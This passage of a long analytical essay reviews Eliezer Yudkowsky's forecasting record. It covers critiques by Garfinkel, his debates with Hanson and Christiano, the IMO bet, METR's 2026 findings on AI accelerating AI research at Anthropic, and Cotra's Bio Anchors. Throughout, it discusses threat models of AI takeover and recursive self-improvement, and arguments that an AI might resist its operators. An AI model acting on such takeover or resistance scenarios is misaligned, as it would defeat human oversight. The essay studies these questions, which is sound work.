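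Besides the date, Garfinkel cited Flare, a programming language the institute was designing to write its AI in. The foreword to its documentation, "Earth Needs Flare", promised concepts that no one had ever seen before and solutions to problems that were out of reach in any other language. Garfinkel had not evaluated Flare and was not sure that Yudkowsky had written the foreword. But he saw little sign that anyone in AI had since used Flare or Yudkowsky's designs for a thinking machine from the same years.

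In a recruiting essay, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, which Garfinkel places around 2005, Yudkowsky told would-be colleagues that he had a considerably deeper theory of AI than the one he had put online, and that a project using it might need fewer people, provided they were brilliant. If that date is right, he was in his mid-twenties and writing after the years he disowned, which makes the essay harder to excuse than his claims about nanotechnology. A defender objected that Yudkowsky never said other approaches would fail, so the later success of deep learning, which trains large networks on data, does not prove him wrong. Garfinkel answered that nobody had built anything significant on the theory in a decade and a half, and that he saw no sign of a slower path to the same goal. Garfinkel had not properly read the main technical paper and was judging the work by its results.

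The next examples concern arguments, and how they turned out is mostly a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the argument at that time had gaps too large to justify such a figure, mainly because it relied on the assumption of a very sudden takeoff, an idea many researchers have since moved away from. The critic thought the argument was tight and 50% was probably too low. He denied that the argument needed a sudden takeoff, since an AI that overtakes humanity in a year is about as alarming as one that does so in a week. Garfinkel then cited Yudkowsky's own summary from a 2016 exchange with Caplan, in which rapid capability gains are one of three premises. Their views turned out to be fairly similar, since the critic accepted as a core premise that takeoff would last between a week and ten years.

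"Coherence arguments" start from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's choices obey a few rules of consistency, he acts as though he were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, his utility. Someone who breaks the rules can lose money. Suppose a man prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap he likes. A trader can take him from apple to plum to pear and back to apple, leaving him three pennies poorer. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky based his case on an argument of this sort. He argued that a powerful AI would avoid such losses, so we should expect it to pursue some goal consistently.

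Shah objects, and Garfinkel agrees, that the theorem rules out almost nothing. Any pattern of behaviour can be assigned utility, so a robot that only twitches for ever is consistent if twitching has the highest utility. Consistency alone doesn't imply that an AI will gather resources or resist its operators.

The critic, who had spent more than five hours on the question, offered a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky, in which his argument rests mainly on competition and economic efficiency. On this reading, systems that waste resources lose out to systems that don't, so the survivors will tend to look like efficient pursuers of goals, and the theorem plays only a supporting role. According to the critic, Yudkowsky had never offered the theorem as sufficient by itself. Garfinkel had not considered this reading. If it is what Yudkowsky meant, the example shows at most that many readers misunderstood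 him.

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with the failures. Yudkowsky had written about his youthful mistakes, but mainly to explain why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI. Garfinkel could find nothing on what the nanotechnology scare or the early timelines had taught Yudkowsky about forecasting. The critic thought the complaint was unfair because Yudkowsky had openly disowned the two clear failures and still believed the arguments in the disputed cases, so he could hardly admit being wrong about them.

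Another reader then found a relevant passage in a dialogue by Yudkowsky. It describes "a certain teenaged futurist", Yudkowsky himself, who in 1999 expected "nanowar" before 2015 and gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off. Yudkowsky calls him "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", but excuses him for not stating probabilities, saying that almost nobody did in 1999. The forerunners of effective altruism could not have known to, he writes, because "I haven't told them to do that yet!" The reader took this as a straightforward admission of error, though it is a rather proud one. Others in the thread disputed the history. Hanson had written about betting on scientific questions in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, and Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* came out in 2005, before the essays in which Yudkowsky taught his readers to think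 in probabilities.

### What cherry-picked examples can show

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and told readers that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thinks cherry-picking is normally bad, even with a warning, but hoped it was fair in this case because many readers already revere Yudkowsky, who often draws attention to his own successes. Yudkowsky had not had time to check the draft, and Garfinkel thought there was around a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something.

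The two clear failures are the predictions about nanotechnology and home-made AI, and how much weight they deserve depends on what the auditor chose them from. Suppose one forecaster is wrong on 10% of such questions and another on 60%. If the auditor draws two predictions at random, both will be wrong 1% of the time with the better forecaster and 36% of the time with the worse one, so two failures are evidence, by 36 to 1, that he has the worse forecaster. If he instead searches a hundred predictions for two failures, he will almost certainly find them with either forecaster, so finding them doesn't help him tell which one he has.

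Now suppose the forecaster made only four predictions that mattered, and the auditor checked all four and reports at least two failures. The chance of this is about 5% for the better forecaster and 82% for the worse, so the report is about 16 times as likely if the forecaster is the worse one. A few failures can therefore be strong evidence when they come from only a few predictions.

Garfinkel first meant to write that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and to give the main belief for each stage. People have few such beliefs in a lifetime. But he decided that he couldn't defend the category, which was vague, or his choice of examples, which were the first that came to mind, so he called them cherry-picked instead. That was honest, but it made the list much less persuasive. The list is still enough to refute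 the view that Yudkowsky's record is spotless, but Garfinkel's verdict, "at best fairly mixed", would fit most people who have forecast anything difficult. The nanotechnology example holds up better than the others, since few people ever start an institute because of a forecast.

A fair audit would begin with a rule for choosing cases, such as including every dated claim about technology in Yudkowsky's essays and mailing-list posts from a given period. The rule would also apply to his admirers, whose stories about Go and the stock market are just as hand-picked.

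It would also need other people to compare him with, preferably ones who answered the same questions at the same time. The critic was confident of being able to write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Nobody in the thread put this to the test. (Ngo thought a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground.)

Scoring the predictions would also require probabilities that the forecaster had stated beforehand. Yudkowsky's "my own guess" of 1999 might have meant 55% or 95%, and rereading the text can't settle which. The difference matters under the Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For an event that never happened, a forecast of 55% scores 0.30, slightly worse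 than 50% would, while 95% scores 0.90, which is far worse.

Where events have not settled a case, Yudkowsky's score depends largely on the auditor's own opinions. Garfinkel puts the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single-digit percentages, and he found the old arguments full of gaps. The critic puts it above 50% and found the arguments sound.

Jotto999 welcomed Garfinkel's post, and a commenter asked why somebody who had demanded numerical forecasts accepted qualitative ones once they counted against Yudkowsky. Jotto999 conceded that Garfinkel had not produced a proper forecasting record either, but thought that when a person without one hints at great foresight, it is fair to point to things he seems to have got wrong, even if they can't be scored. That is a reasonable reply to a boast, but it doesn't give newcomers a numerical measure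 of Yudkowsky's accuracy.

### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel added long reflections to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He now thought its central thesis, that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers, was "importantly under-supported". Garfinkel believed that Yudkowsky's bad predictions at least cancelled out the reasons for giving him extra weight, namely his long study of the subject and his part in inventing the arguments, but had done little to show it. He would now either defend the claim properly or present the post simply as some evidence about how reliable the estimates are.

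He also regretted not explaining how he found the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away thinking Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised, while he kept meeting people who thought it was exceptionally good. He might drop the coherence example, and he would say only that the arguments of the 2000s did not justify great confidence in a fast takeoff.

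Garfinkel kept the charge of a "substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He considered the objection that a hostile reader could compile such a list about anybody, and again rejected the comparison with school essays. Very few people in their late teens or early twenties conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and spend years working to prevent it. He found this impressive in some ways but still thought it suggested bias. This charge is narrower than the one he withdrew, and the evidence supports it better. A reader can accept that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and still not know whose estimates to prefer.

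### The case for the defence

Kokotajlo, who had been reading LessWrong for about nine years, remembered that when he started, Yudkowsky was at one end of the debate, arguing that human-level AI was very important and coming sooner than people thought. People at the other end thought it would never come or never matter, and those in the middle thought it was 50 to 100 years away. By 2022 many people had moved towards Yudkowsky's view, and he has plainly been right about the importance of AI. This is an important point in his favor, but Garfinkel does not credit him for it in any of his examples.

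In the comments, Garfinkel gave Yudkowsky credit but denied that his probabilities therefore deserved more trust than those of people who had moved toward his view. Suppose that in 2020 someone put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, but to nowhere near 50%. That person may have had valuable insights that others missed and still have been wildly overconfident.

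Garfinkel observed in his reflections that some people are early to an idea because they are more confident than the evidence allows. A pioneer may also be attached to his theory, whereas someone who comes round to it, as Karnofsky did after publicly dismissing the danger, has at least shown that he can change his mind. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, but not because of their influence. If Yudkowsky had never published his writing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, his judgement would deserve as much trust as it does now.

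Another defence, raised in the comments on Jotto999's post, applies to anyone who predicts human extinction. If such a prediction comes true, nobody survives to score it, so anyone able to audit these predictions will find that they have all failed so far, however reasonable they were. This slightly weakens the nanotechnology prediction as evidence against Yudkowsky, because nobody would have been alive in 2011 to confirm it. The prediction still counts against him, because people would have seen the nanotechnology arrive before the catastrophe, which did not happen.

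### Later reassessments

The blogger omnizoid returned to the subject on 27 August 2023 with a post entitled *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. Its examples come from philosophy: the nature of consciousness, the theory of rational decision, and whether animals have experiences. Events cannot settle these questions as they settle a forecast, so the post judges Yudkowsky by omnizoid's own views on contested questions. Garfinkel's disputed examples have the same weakness. The post might still help readers who want to know whether Yudkowsky is also highly confident outside technology. It scored a modest 46 points on the EA Forum and below zero on LessWrong. Unwillingness to hear Yudkowsky criticised does not easily explain the LessWrong score, since Jotto999's critical post had 339 points there.

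In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) asked whether MIRI had been right, around 2013, to plan on building a world-altering "friendly" AI itself. He had argued with Yudkowsky about such questions of strategy more than a decade before. He expected a defender to say that the plan was worth trying because nobody then knew how hard alignment would be, and it might have proved easy.

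Commenters soon debated whether this had been the plan. One, who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered them working on the alignment problem, building a public field around it, and trying to make powerful people more sensible. Another shared a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky describes his job as working out a design for a friendly AI and then building it himself. The video strengthens one of Garfinkel's examples, because it shows that the 2001 hope of a small institute building the AI itself lasted at least several years beyond the work Yudkowsky disowned.

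It is harder to say whether the plan was a bad one, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. According to one reply to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, whoever builds such an AI in future can be expected to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse, since they will face the same unavoidable problems. Another reply addressed the suspicion that MIRI had helped start the race it feared. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, reportedly learned of the idea of general AI from a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky could have done both without any plan to build an AI, as the second reply pointed out, and the plan itself probably didn't make anyone move faster.

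Wei Dai had favoured making people more intelligent before anyone attempted a friendly AI, and the MIRI researchers' friend now agreed that this seemed the better approach. The friend did not think Yudkowsky should lose much credit over it. In an early paper, Yudkowsky had written that he did "not assign strong confidence" to friendly AI being easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might switch jobs if a better technique turned up. An auditor looking only for overconfidence would have missed that sentence.

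## Scoring Yudkowsky's debates with Hanson and Christiano

Garfinkel picked his own examples and had nobody to compare Yudkowsky with. A long public debate partly solves both problems, because a later reader can score the whole text and compare two people who answered the same questions at the same time. Yudkowsky has had two such debates about takeoff, one with Hanson that began in 2008 and one with Christiano in 2021 and 2022. Garfinkel counted the Hanson debate among his disputed examples.

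### A brain in a box in a basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in blog posts on Overcoming Bias, met for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and kept writing on the subject until 2013. The collected text is about 700 pages long. They agreed on a good deal. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and make the economy grow very quickly, and neither claimed to know in which decade it would arrive.

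Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or FOOM. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "local" he meant that a single AI would pull ahead of everything else in the world, because each improvement it made to itself would help it make the next. A recurring image in the Jane Street debate is a brain in a box in a basement that grows until it can out-think humanity. Yudkowsky considered this a practical possibility, and his institute still hoped to build such an AI.

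Hanson thought no single project could do so much alone. He expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, as had happened with earlier technologies, through thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also thought the first machine intelligences were slightly more likely to be emulations (detailed scans of human brains run on computers) than programs written by hand.

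They also disagreed about computing power. Yudkowsky expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the role of data, which they called "content". Hanson believed an AI would need much of the knowledge humanity has built up. He therefore admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed facts about the world into a logical database by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the right design could rediscover most human knowledge for itself, and that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string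 and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would lose almost everything except perhaps the ability to count.

### 1a3orn's scoring

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong user 1a3orn searched this text for predictions that the following fifteen years had tested. For each one, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five of the predictions seemed fairly easy to score.

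Yudkowsky won two of his disputes with Hanson. Modern AI systems do not need Cyc, and Hanson had conceded by 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information or the wrong kind. AI is also well ahead of brain emulation, though 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for this because both men had been so unsure about dates.

Hanson won the other three. Yudkowsky concluded from the many incompatible AI designs of 2008 that AIs would have great difficulty sharing what they had learned, even if the same programmers had built them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge. AI designs did converge, largely on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and engineers now routinely reuse parts of one network in another. Yudkowsky also expected improvements to one AI project to be of little use to others, but a better transformer helps with speech, images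 and text. He also underrated computing power. 1a3orn dates the deep learning revolution to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program whose most important step was running a much larger network on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that weighting the topics differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The three-to-two score overstates Hanson's lead. As 1a3orn noted, the question about sharing improvements mirrors the one about sharing knowledge, and Hanson won both because AI designs became standardised. If they are counted as one question, the score is two all. The result then depends on whether computing power matters more than Cyc, and it is hard to dispute that it does.

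Readers objected to several of the verdicts. Some would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge, since averaging two networks' weights can usually combine what they know only if both began training from the same point, and companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Others replied that researchers had joined language models to vision models, and that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on GPT-4's output. Yudkowsky had written about AIs exchanging thoughts with each other, which 1a3orn agreed was not happening, so Hanson wins this point only if exchanges arranged by human engineers count.

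Another reader suggested that if someone could send the researchers of 2008 either modern chips or the past decade's papers, the papers might help them more. A related defence of Yudkowsky was that a laptop can run a respectable language model once somebody else has paid to train it. These are fair reasons to think that algorithms mattered a lot, but they aren't enough to defend his estimate, which was for a human-level mind on a desktop from 2008. The laptops dated from 2023, and the models were well below human level and couldn't go on learning.

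### How both sides could claim success

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, since the program played better without using centuries of human expertise. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content. OpenAI later trained GPT-4, a far more general system, on a large part of everything people have written. 1a3orn thought neither man could claim to have won the argument about content.

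Yudkowsky later claimed GPT-3 as evidence for his side as well. In his debate with Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that humans have no special brain region for designing cars, so a general design should be able to handle many fields. He added that simple systems had turned out to generalise even better than he had argued. 1a3orn searched the 700 pages of the Hanson debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky had said in that debate that human-level AI would work across many fields and might need only about ten more insights, but neither claim implies that its design would be simple. He also treats the success of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, as an embarrassment to people who listened to Hanson, but by his own account he didn't predict it either, and he lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

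The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is hard to score because each held several views, and deep learning counts against some of both men's. It uses simple, general networks that learn for themselves, which counts against Cyc and anyone who expected engineers to build each skill separately. It also takes enormous computing power, human data and a large industry, which counts against the idea of a lone inventor building AI in a basement. Who seems to have won therefore depends on whether a reader remembers the debate as hand-coding against learning, which favors Yudkowsky, or as a lone inventor against an industry, which favors Hanson. One reviewer of 1a3orn's post compared this to astrology, which they described as the skill of writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions.

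None of the five scored predictions was about the speed of takeoff. By 2023, no AI had improved itself enough to show whether takeoff would last hours or decades.

### Christiano and the same near future

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff for economic reasons. If a technology is about to become enormously valuable, many people will already be investing in it and selling worse versions, so progress should come in steps. He could imagine a company spending a billion dollars a year on a product and then starting to earn about as much from it, but he found it crazy to expect one to spend $100 million and then take over the world. He still expects growth to accelerate until it transforms the world within years, so by "gradual" he does not mean slow or safe.

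Yudkowsky expects an abrupt takeoff, in which life goes on mostly as usual until an AI crosses some threshold and the world ends soon after. He pointed to human evolution, where a modest change in ape brains led to civilisation. Christiano answered that investors, unlike evolution, plan ahead and look for small changes with large payoffs.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into bets in late 2021, they found few. Yudkowsky explained that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, because he expected the trends to hold until near the end of the world. They clearly differed on whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano thought it might well do so, and Yudkowsky considered it much less likely. But a bet on this would be settled only shortly before the end. Christiano admitted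 that the terms he proposed made it very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

Christiano still thought they must disagree about something that would happen sooner. Yudkowsky often said that events kept surprising people who believed in smooth progress. Christiano reasoned that if that was true, Yudkowsky should be able to predict some of those events better than he could. He offered to bet on test scores, company revenues, self-driving cars or almost anything else. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano publish his predictions for the next five years and get credit for whatever came true.

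### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement that would be settled by a set date. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which top school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold and never gave a higher figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

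In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

The usual way to score such forecasts is to compare how much probability each person gave the outcome that occurred. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky gains log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, whereas with no gold she would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1.

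Yudkowsky stood to gain 1 bit and lose only 0.13, but he too thought the outcome unlikely. If 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, from each such forecast, so he would need about twenty of them to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano urged him to name a higher probability so that more would be at stake. At 50%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2.6 bits from the gold medals but risked losing 0.9.

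Doubling Yudkowsky's weight because of this forecast was probably too large an update. A commenter thought observers should shift their trust by a factor of more like 1.05 than 2, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about the doubling into a footnote. The forecast reflected a few hours of Christiano's thinking and rather less of Yudkowsky's, and it only loosely tested their views on takeoff.

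Beating Christiano here did not take unusual foresight either. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, another gave 30%, and a prediction market on the question stood at 58% before a trader who thought that far too high pushed it down to 40%. Christiano was uneasy that his position was the more unusual one. The result shows that Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano about Olympiad mathematics, but it is no reason to trust him over an ordinary machine learning researcher, who would apparently have done better than either.

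### What the gold medal meant

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as a sign that his forecasts were too confident in general. But he didn't think it would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems, or about forecasting by extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would change his probabilities in the same direction, but by less.

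Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest of 2025 by the rule Christiano had set. That result fits his 4% forecast, but he gets no points against Yudkowsky, who had not given a figure for the hardest problem.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the results revealed little because of the choice of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that AI models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included so many problems at 25 or below. Google had already reported in May 2025 that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Solving five easier problems therefore showed little new, and failing at the sixth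 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since each had one attempt at each problem and left no logical gaps in the five it solved.

Yudkowsky's win still stands, because Epoch AI was comparing the medals with what AI could do a few months earlier, whereas the forecast dated from 2021. But Epoch AI's comparison does make the win weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano explained in 2022 that he put the probability of gold as high as 8% mainly because, in four attempts, an AI might get one unusually easy exam. It got one on the last attempt, and by then several systems were already close to gold, so the medals were hardly a sudden leap.

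### AI that speeds up AI research

Better evidence on takeoff came in November 2026 from inside the AI company Anthropic. For eleven weeks that autumn, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development, the feedback loop central to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument.

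Anthropic's models had been improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

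The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on that measure was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. A reader who accepts the 80% is therefore deferring to METR in the strict sense, because she cannot see or check its most important reasons.

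In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, explains why a doubling of overall progress is more dramatic than it sounds. She reasons that a model's ability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if only the methods are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four to nine times. As the easy discoveries run out, keeping up the pace takes a larger increase, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

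The evidence on speed so far looks more like Christiano's gradual ramp than Yudkowsky's takeoff in weeks or hours, since the pace of progress only doubled over about a year. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once the feedback loop is strong, and Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If that happened before the world economy had doubled within a four-year period, Yudkowsky would be right on the point that he and Christiano had struggled to bet on.

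Whether the speedup will compound is still disputed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting shorter timelines but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. He divided the feedback loop into three steps: better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must produce more research, and more research must produce better AI. He found the first step much stronger than he had thought and the third a little stronger. Some economists had doubted the second, arguing that extra labour would achieve little without extra computing power for experiments. A doubling of the pace refutes the strongest version of that view, but Davidson thought a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

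The finding about training compute supports Yudkowsky's position on algorithms, since better methods now seem to be driving the acceleration. It doesn't support his claim about the desktop computer, because the researchers finding those methods have vast computing power for their experiments.

The evidence on locality is mixed. Anthropic gains from internal models that other companies can't use, and that could let one developer pull ahead, as Yudkowsky expected. Yet the company explained its redactions by saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, one project's discoveries are useful to its rivals, as Hanson predicted and Yudkowsky doubted. Anthropic is also a large company preparing to sell shares to the public, unlike the small basement project in Yudkowsky's scenario.

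The findings surprised many people in the field, but not the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that he was surprised METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The well-known researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for arguing since 2008, long before there was data on it, that the feedback loop would occur. But he did not say when it would start or how strong it would be at first, so his record on those points can't be compared with Greenblatt's.

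### A bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky has also bet on whether AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan (2017) announced in January of that year that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth" on the 2030 date.

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the event. That can't work for a bet on the end of the world, because if Yudkowsky is right, there will be nobody to pay him and nothing to buy. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist must therefore pay first, so that the pessimist has extra money to spend while the world lasts.

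Although each side stakes $100, Yudkowsky could expect to gain from the bet even if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 below 50%, because the bet is also a loan, paid out in 2017 and repaid thirteen years later. If savings earn 2% a year above inflation, he would have to put aside about $155 in 2017 to have $200 in 2030. The bet is then worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of having to repay below 100/155, or 65%, and so the chance of extinction above 35%. At 5.5% interest, $100 grows to $200, so even someone certain that the world will survive would lose nothing by taking the bet. For this reason Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

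A pessimist also gains little from being paid early. If he saves the money to be sure of repaying it, he can't enjoy it, and if he spends it, he may never repay the optimist.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for betting. Caplan had won all his public bets, and Yudkowsky, who strongly preferred that the world survive, wrote into the terms that he was trying to exploit this streak. Caplan later said that Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples" but that for years nobody else had tried to make the same bet. Greg Colburn then accepted $250 from Caplan on the same terms.

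## Reassessing the forecasts of Open Philanthropy and its circle

In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and its allies in effective altruism of relying for years on timelines that were too long and risk estimates that were too low, and of using those estimates to decide who got money. These forecasters were more cautious than he was, but people deferred to them at least as readily as to him. Clarke's respondents had deferred to Cotra on timelines more than to anyone else.

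### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "Bio Anchors", forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. It would have to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in just under four years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out Cotra's method. She first estimated how much computing a human brain does. She then asked how much computing it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a neural network that does as much. Nobody knew, so she used six guesses, or anchors. One starts from the computing a single brain does during its lifetime, and another from the computing all animal brains have done since neurons evolved. Her median figures ran from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor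 to about 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor.

Cotra then assumed that the computing needed for training would halve every two to three and a half years as methods improved, up to some limit. Meanwhile, chips would get cheaper and companies would spend more, so they could afford more computing. Each anchor therefore gives a date at which a company could afford the training. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and the combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

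Even in a simplified version of the model, the forecast depends heavily on the weights given to the anchors. If the computing required halves every three years and the amount affordable doubles every two, the gap between them shrinks tenfold about every four years. Two anchors that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude then give dates about fifty years apart. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of around 2030.

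In late 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the report in a long essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computation used by brains or by evolution had no bearing on how much engineers would need, since they would build AGI in a different way. Alexander read the essay as also arguing that AI advances through unpredictable changes of method, and that the next one could make AI much easier to build. Yudkowsky has since summed up his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

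In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a point estimate. The biological anchors report did not need to assume that transformative AI would come from the machine learning of 2020, because if brute force would be enough by some date, a cleverer method could only bring that date forward. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky stressed that even the report's most extreme requirements would probably become affordable this century. This is a sensible use of the calculation, but people repeated the report's median, which is not a bound.

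Another defender, a researcher who had worked at an AI lab funded by Open Philanthropy, said the method was bad but better than every other way of forecasting timelines. He granted that it relies on the odd assumption that if human-made devices in many fields fall short of their natural counterparts by about the same factor, computers might fall short of brains by that factor too. The evidence for this was an eight-page document, and he would have liked more comparisons, including some from 1950 or 2000 to see whether the factor held over time.

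*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* explains why such assumptions matter so much. Someone estimating the number of car dealerships in America might multiply five guesses together. If each is off by a factor of two, the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. But the errors only cancel if every guess has some connection to the facts. Nematode worms do more than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and they had little to do with how humans came to think. Alexander argued that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result. His critic thought their presence was a reason to distrust the process that produced the other anchors.

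In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and with understanding that more computing would keep producing better AI, which many of her critics had doubted. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible and puts the error at about twenty years. Cotra had already moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022.

Cotra's assumption about how quickly methods would improve probably accounts for part of the error. The main study she used had found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months, but she assumed a much slower rate for transformative AI. In the simplified version above, a gap of ten factors of ten closes in about forty years if the requirement halves every three years, and in about twenty-seven if it halves every 16 months. Cotra could therefore have reached a much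 earlier date with the same method, so the miss does not by itself prove Yudkowsky's claim that the method was worthless.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

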